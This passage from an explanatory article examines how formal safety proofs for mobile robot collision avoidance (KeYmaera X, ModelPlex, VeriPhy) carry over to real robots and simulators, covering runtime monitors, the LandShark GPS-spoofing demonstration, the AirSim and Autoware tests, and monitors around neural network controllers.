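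"At least one run" is an even weaker claim here than on the empty lane, because the run includes the obstacle's choices. The formula would be true even if the robot could get across only for some of those choices. The deadline version is stronger because it covers every choice the obstacle can make within its limits. If the robot is at rest 4 m before the crossing and the obstacle has 5 m to go at no less than 0.5 m/s, the obstacle passes within 10 s and the robot needs at most another 2.88 s, including its reaction time.

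Both versions assume that the obstacle always moves at some minimum speed above zero. Otherwise it could stop on the crossing, and no robot could get past. As an alternative, Mitsch and colleagues mention using a traffic light to limit how long the crossing may stay blocked. The minimum-speed assumption also excludes a driver who stops to let the robot through and a second robot with the same controller, which may stop and wait as well. The theorem therefore doesn't cover two such robots meeting at a crossing.

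## Do the proofs carry over to real robots?

Neither the 2013 paper nor the 2017 paper reports a trial with a physical robot. Their guarantees apply to a real robot only while it behaves like the model. Mitsch and colleagues propose checking for deviations while the robot runs, using ModelPlex, a method Mitsch and Platzer published in 2016. Other projects ran physical trials. They involved some of the same people but mostly used other models.

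### From a proof to a runtime check

ModelPlex compares two snapshots of the robot, one from before a step and one from after it. The question is whether the verified model could have produced the second from the first. In dL this is a diamond formula:

```
⟨model⟩(x = x⁺)
```

Here x stands for the values in the first snapshot and x⁺ for those in the second. A robot can't evaluate this formula 20 times a second, because the model contains differential equations and open choices. KeYmaera X therefore converts the formula into plain arithmetic in advance. It reduces the loop to a single round, replaces the motion with the limits on that motion, and works through the branches of the controller. Each step comes with a proof that any pair of snapshots satisfying the new condition also satisfies the old one.

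Franchetti, in *High Assurance Spiral*, a set of lecture slides, lists three such checks. A model monitor looks back at the last cycle for unexpected behaviour in the environment, a controller monitor looks for bugs in the current decision, and a prediction monitor looks ahead to the next cycle. The 2017 paper prints a controller monitor for passive safety. Leaving out some bookkeeping, it requires:

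```
obstacle's measured speed ≤ V, and one of these:
   brake:       a⁺ = −b, nothing else changes
   stay put:    s = 0, a⁺ = 0, ω⁺ = 0
   accelerate:  a⁺ = A, r⁺ ≠ 0, r⁺·ω⁺ = s, gap > passive safe distance
```

Suppose the example robot is driving at 1 m/s and an obstacle 2 m away is moving at 0.8 m/s. The robot's path planner selects full acceleration on a curve of radius 2 m, with a turning rate of 0.5 radians per second. The monitor accepts this because the radius times the turning rate equals the speed, and the gap is more than the required 1.70 m.

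If the obstacle is only 1.60 m away, the monitor rejects the same command and the robot brakes instead. It takes 1 s and 0.50 m to stop. The obstacle can cover at most 1 m in that time, so at least 10 cm remains between them.

The printed monitor is also stricter than a practical robot needs. Because it comes from the basic controller, it rejects a planner's request to hold a steady 1 m/s with 10 m of free space. A monitor derived from the refined controller would accept that request.

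### When an assumption has already failed

A controller monitor checks each command before the motors receive it, so it can block a bad decision, but it can detect a broken assumption about the world only after the fact.

Suppose the example robot is 1.71 m from an obstacle and starts to accelerate, and the obstacle then moves toward it at 2 m/s, twice the assumed maximum. The next check, 0.05 s later, detects the excessive speed and triggers the brakes. By then the gap is 1.56 m, and the obstacle reaches the robot about 0.56 s later. Braking has roughly halved the robot's speed by the time they collide, but passive safety has failed because the robot is still moving at 0.49 m/s.

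The 2017 paper says that ModelPlex monitors trigger the fail-safe action early enough for the robot to stop in time. That holds for bad commands, but not always when the environment violates the model's assumptions. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) state in *VeriPhy* that once the physical assumptions fail, nobody can guarantee that the fallback is safe.

The printed monitor also wouldn't detect weak brakes, because it checks the braking command, not the resulting deceleration. Detecting them requires a model monitor, which compares the robot's measured motion with the equations.

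### The LandShark demonstration

The closest thing to a physical test of the 2013 and 2017 rule came from a project on protecting military vehicles against attackers. *High-Assurance SPIRAL*, by Franchetti, Low, Mitsch, Platzer and colleagues, describes how the team derived a monitor with KeYmaera X and then turned it into software with a code generator called SPIRAL. The software ran on the LandShark, a small military ground robot, where it could overrule a malicious operator who tried to drive into an obstacle.

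The monitor enforces passive safety with the same safe distance as the 2017 paper, but it accepts any acceleration between −b and A. The C function that Franchetti and colleagues print covers only the distance condition, which they rewrite as a polynomial in the robot's speed. For the example robot the test would be

```
0.5·s² + 1.1·s + 0.1025 < gap
```

which gives the familiar 1.70 m at 1 m/s. Everything except s and the gap is fixed in advance, so the check takes only about 100 processor cycles, or less than 30 billionths of a second on the 3.6 GHz processor they used.

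Computers round real numbers, and a rounding error could make a narrowly false condition appear true. The code therefore calculates with intervals that are certain to contain the actual values. Its answer can be true, false or unknown.

Franchetti lists four runs for the demonstration:

1. no obstacle avoidance and no attack
2. obstacle avoidance switched on
3. obstacle avoidance during an attack with false GPS signals
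4. the same attack, with a detector for false signals added

With the monitor on, the LandShark stopped in front of the obstacle. Under the GPS attack it ran over a cone, because the monitor was using the wrong position for the robot when it checked the distance. With the detector added, the robot detected that its GPS and wheel sensors disagreed, and braked in time. Franchetti and colleagues give no speeds, stopping distances or number of repetitions. The demonstration shows that the rule can run on a robot and stop it, but not how reliably.

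The 2017 theorems assume that position errors stay within a known maximum, but an attacker could cause larger ones. The detector helps only if it reacts quickly enough, and its reaction time depends on the size of the error. Franchetti and colleagues measured this on a different robot, the CoBot, by making one of its four wheel sensors under-report the distance travelled. Detection took 2.8 s on average when the sensor left out half the distance, 50 s when it left out 10%, and more than six minutes when it left out 5%. These were sensor faults, not GPS attacks, but they suggest that a slow drift would be much harder to detect than a sudden jump.

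The project's final report, Carnegie Mellon University's *High-Assurance SPIRAL* (2017), adds that the same collision monitor ran on an American-built car, though Franchetti's slides mention only a simulator of that car. The project also put its technology on a quadcopter, a self-driving truck and an aircraft called the Unmanned Little Bird, but the report names only the LandShark and the car as platforms for this monitor.

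### VeriPhy: a proof down to machine code

Bohrer and colleagues point out that SPIRAL can't prove that the machine code preserves the model's meaning, because it handles hybrid systems only as text to be rewritten. Their own tool, VeriPhy, extends a proof about the robot's motion to cover the computer's arithmetic and uses a verified compiler to produce the machine code.

The resulting program surrounds an untrusted controller with two checks. A controller monitor tests each command before it takes effect and substitutes a safe fallback if the result is "no" or "unknown". After the robot moves, a second monitor compares the new sensor readings with the model. If that check fails, the program leaves its verified loop and runs unverified recovery code.

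The price was a much simpler model than the one from 2017. The robot drives in a straight line towards an obstacle and can change its speed instantly. It may drive at any speed up to its maximum if

```
distance ≥ ε · maximum speed
```

and otherwise has to stop. The model has no curves, no acceleration and no moving obstacles.

Bohrer and colleagues ran the program on a GoPiGo3, a small robot built around a Raspberry Pi computer. It started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove towards it at 10 to 25 cm/s. Each control cycle took up to 220 ms, mainly because the distance sensor was slow to read, so the rule required 5.5 cm of clearance at top speed. The model assumes the robot stops instantly, but the real one needs about 2.5 cm, so the team subtracted that from the measured distance.

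The tests used a correct controller and a faulty one that jumped to full speed near the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped with about 2.6 cm to spare. The robot also stopped before it reached an obstacle that moved towards it, although the proof doesn't cover that case. The plots show four runs on the real robot, too few to estimate a failure rate.

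Two details limit what these runs establish. The laser sensor detects an obstacle only about 94% of the time, while the proof assumes correct readings. The results for simulated hostile obstacles are also unclear. According to the text, the fallback kept the robot safe, but the plot's caption refers to collisions caused by the environment.

### Following waypoints in a simulator

A year later the group returned to two dimensions in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019). They called the earlier robot model overly simplistic and verified one that accelerates and drives along arcs. Unlike the 2017 model, this one contains no obstacles. A separate planner supplies waypoints and speed limits, and the theorem guarantees that the robot respects the speed limit whenever it is close enough to its waypoint. The planner is responsible for choosing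 a route that avoids obstacles.

The rule for slowing down is nevertheless a relative of the static safe distance. On a straight road, with h for the upper speed limit at the waypoint and δ for the permitted position error, a robot that would exceed the limit needs

```
distance to waypoint ≥ sε + aε²/2 + ((s + aε)² − h²)/(2b) + δ
```

The formula subtracts h²/(2b) because the robot only has to slow to speed h, not stop. On curves, an extra factor of up to 4 allows for the difference between the inner and outer edges of the permitted lane.

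Bohrer and colleagues used VeriPhy to produce the monitors and tested them in AirSim, a driving simulator with more detailed physics than their model. The permitted position error was 1 m. These are the results for the steadiest of their automatic controllers and for amateur human drivers:

| Track | Driver | Average speed (m/s) | Decisions that failed the check | Motion that failed the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
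| Rectangle | Automatic | 6.32 | 0.1% | 8.23% |
| Rectangle | Human | 9.92 | 1.14% | 41.3% |
| Tight turns | Automatic | 3.95 | 1.0% | 3.95% |
| Tight turns | Human | 9.66 | 3.61% | 21.1% |
| Large clover | Automatic | 29.5 | 0.2% | 66% |
| Large clover | Human | 28.9 | 0.29% | 48% |

A cruder controller, which could only steer hard left or hard right, failed to finish the clover track. Bohrer and colleagues report no safety violations in any run. They also write that well-tuned controllers came close to complying with the model in all three environments. The controllers' decisions did, but on the fast clover track the car's motion failed the check two-thirds of the time, so the proof didn't apply to most of that drive.

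The car is supposed to brake whenever its motion fails the check, yet it averaged 29.5 m/s (106 km/h) on the track where its motion failed most often. Perhaps the fallback was inactive in those runs, or it braked only very briefly.

### Driving software and neural networks

In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) adapted the 2019 model to Autoware, an open-source autonomous driving system that people use on real roads. Ishii proved the model's safety and liveness again in a current version of KeYmaera X, then recorded simulated drives through a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo and used a monitor to check the recordings afterwards for whether Autoware had stayed within the model's conditions.

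Ishii set 163 driving tasks in each of two simulators. He cut the recordings into about 2,000 to 2,800 short stretches per simulator, each leading to one waypoint. With a permitted error of 0.2 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed, the car met all the conditions and reached the waypoint in 83.9% of stretches in the simpler simulator and 77.3% in the more detailed one. Reducing the permitted position error to 0.05 m lowered these shares to 63.9% and 43.7%.

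The car never missed its waypoint in a stretch where it met every condition. Ishii takes this as confirmation that the monitor judges arrival soundly. But the proof alone doesn't imply that the car will arrive, because this liveness theorem, too, shows only that it can. The result is therefore evidence about how Autoware drives. That evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, since Ishii left out stretches whose recordings ended before the car arrived, as well as 7 tasks in one simulator and 19 in the other that produced no recordings.

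(Ishii also credits the 2017 paper with a monitoring experiment. Its section on monitoring presents a formula and no experiment.)

The same kind of check can limit a controller that has learned to drive from data. A neural network proposes an acceleration and a curve, the monitor tests them, and the robot brakes if they fail. The safety proof doesn't depend on how the network chooses them, so it applies even if nobody can interpret the network. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer applied this idea in April 2025 to a neural network that drives a car on a highway. Ishii describes the result as a safeguard synthesised with ModelPlex.

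Another option is to prove, before the robot drives, that the network's output will pass the monitor for every permitted input. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer developed this approach in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024). It is harder, but the monitor never has to correct a network verified this way.

Neither method helps if the car's sensors miss an obstacle altogether.
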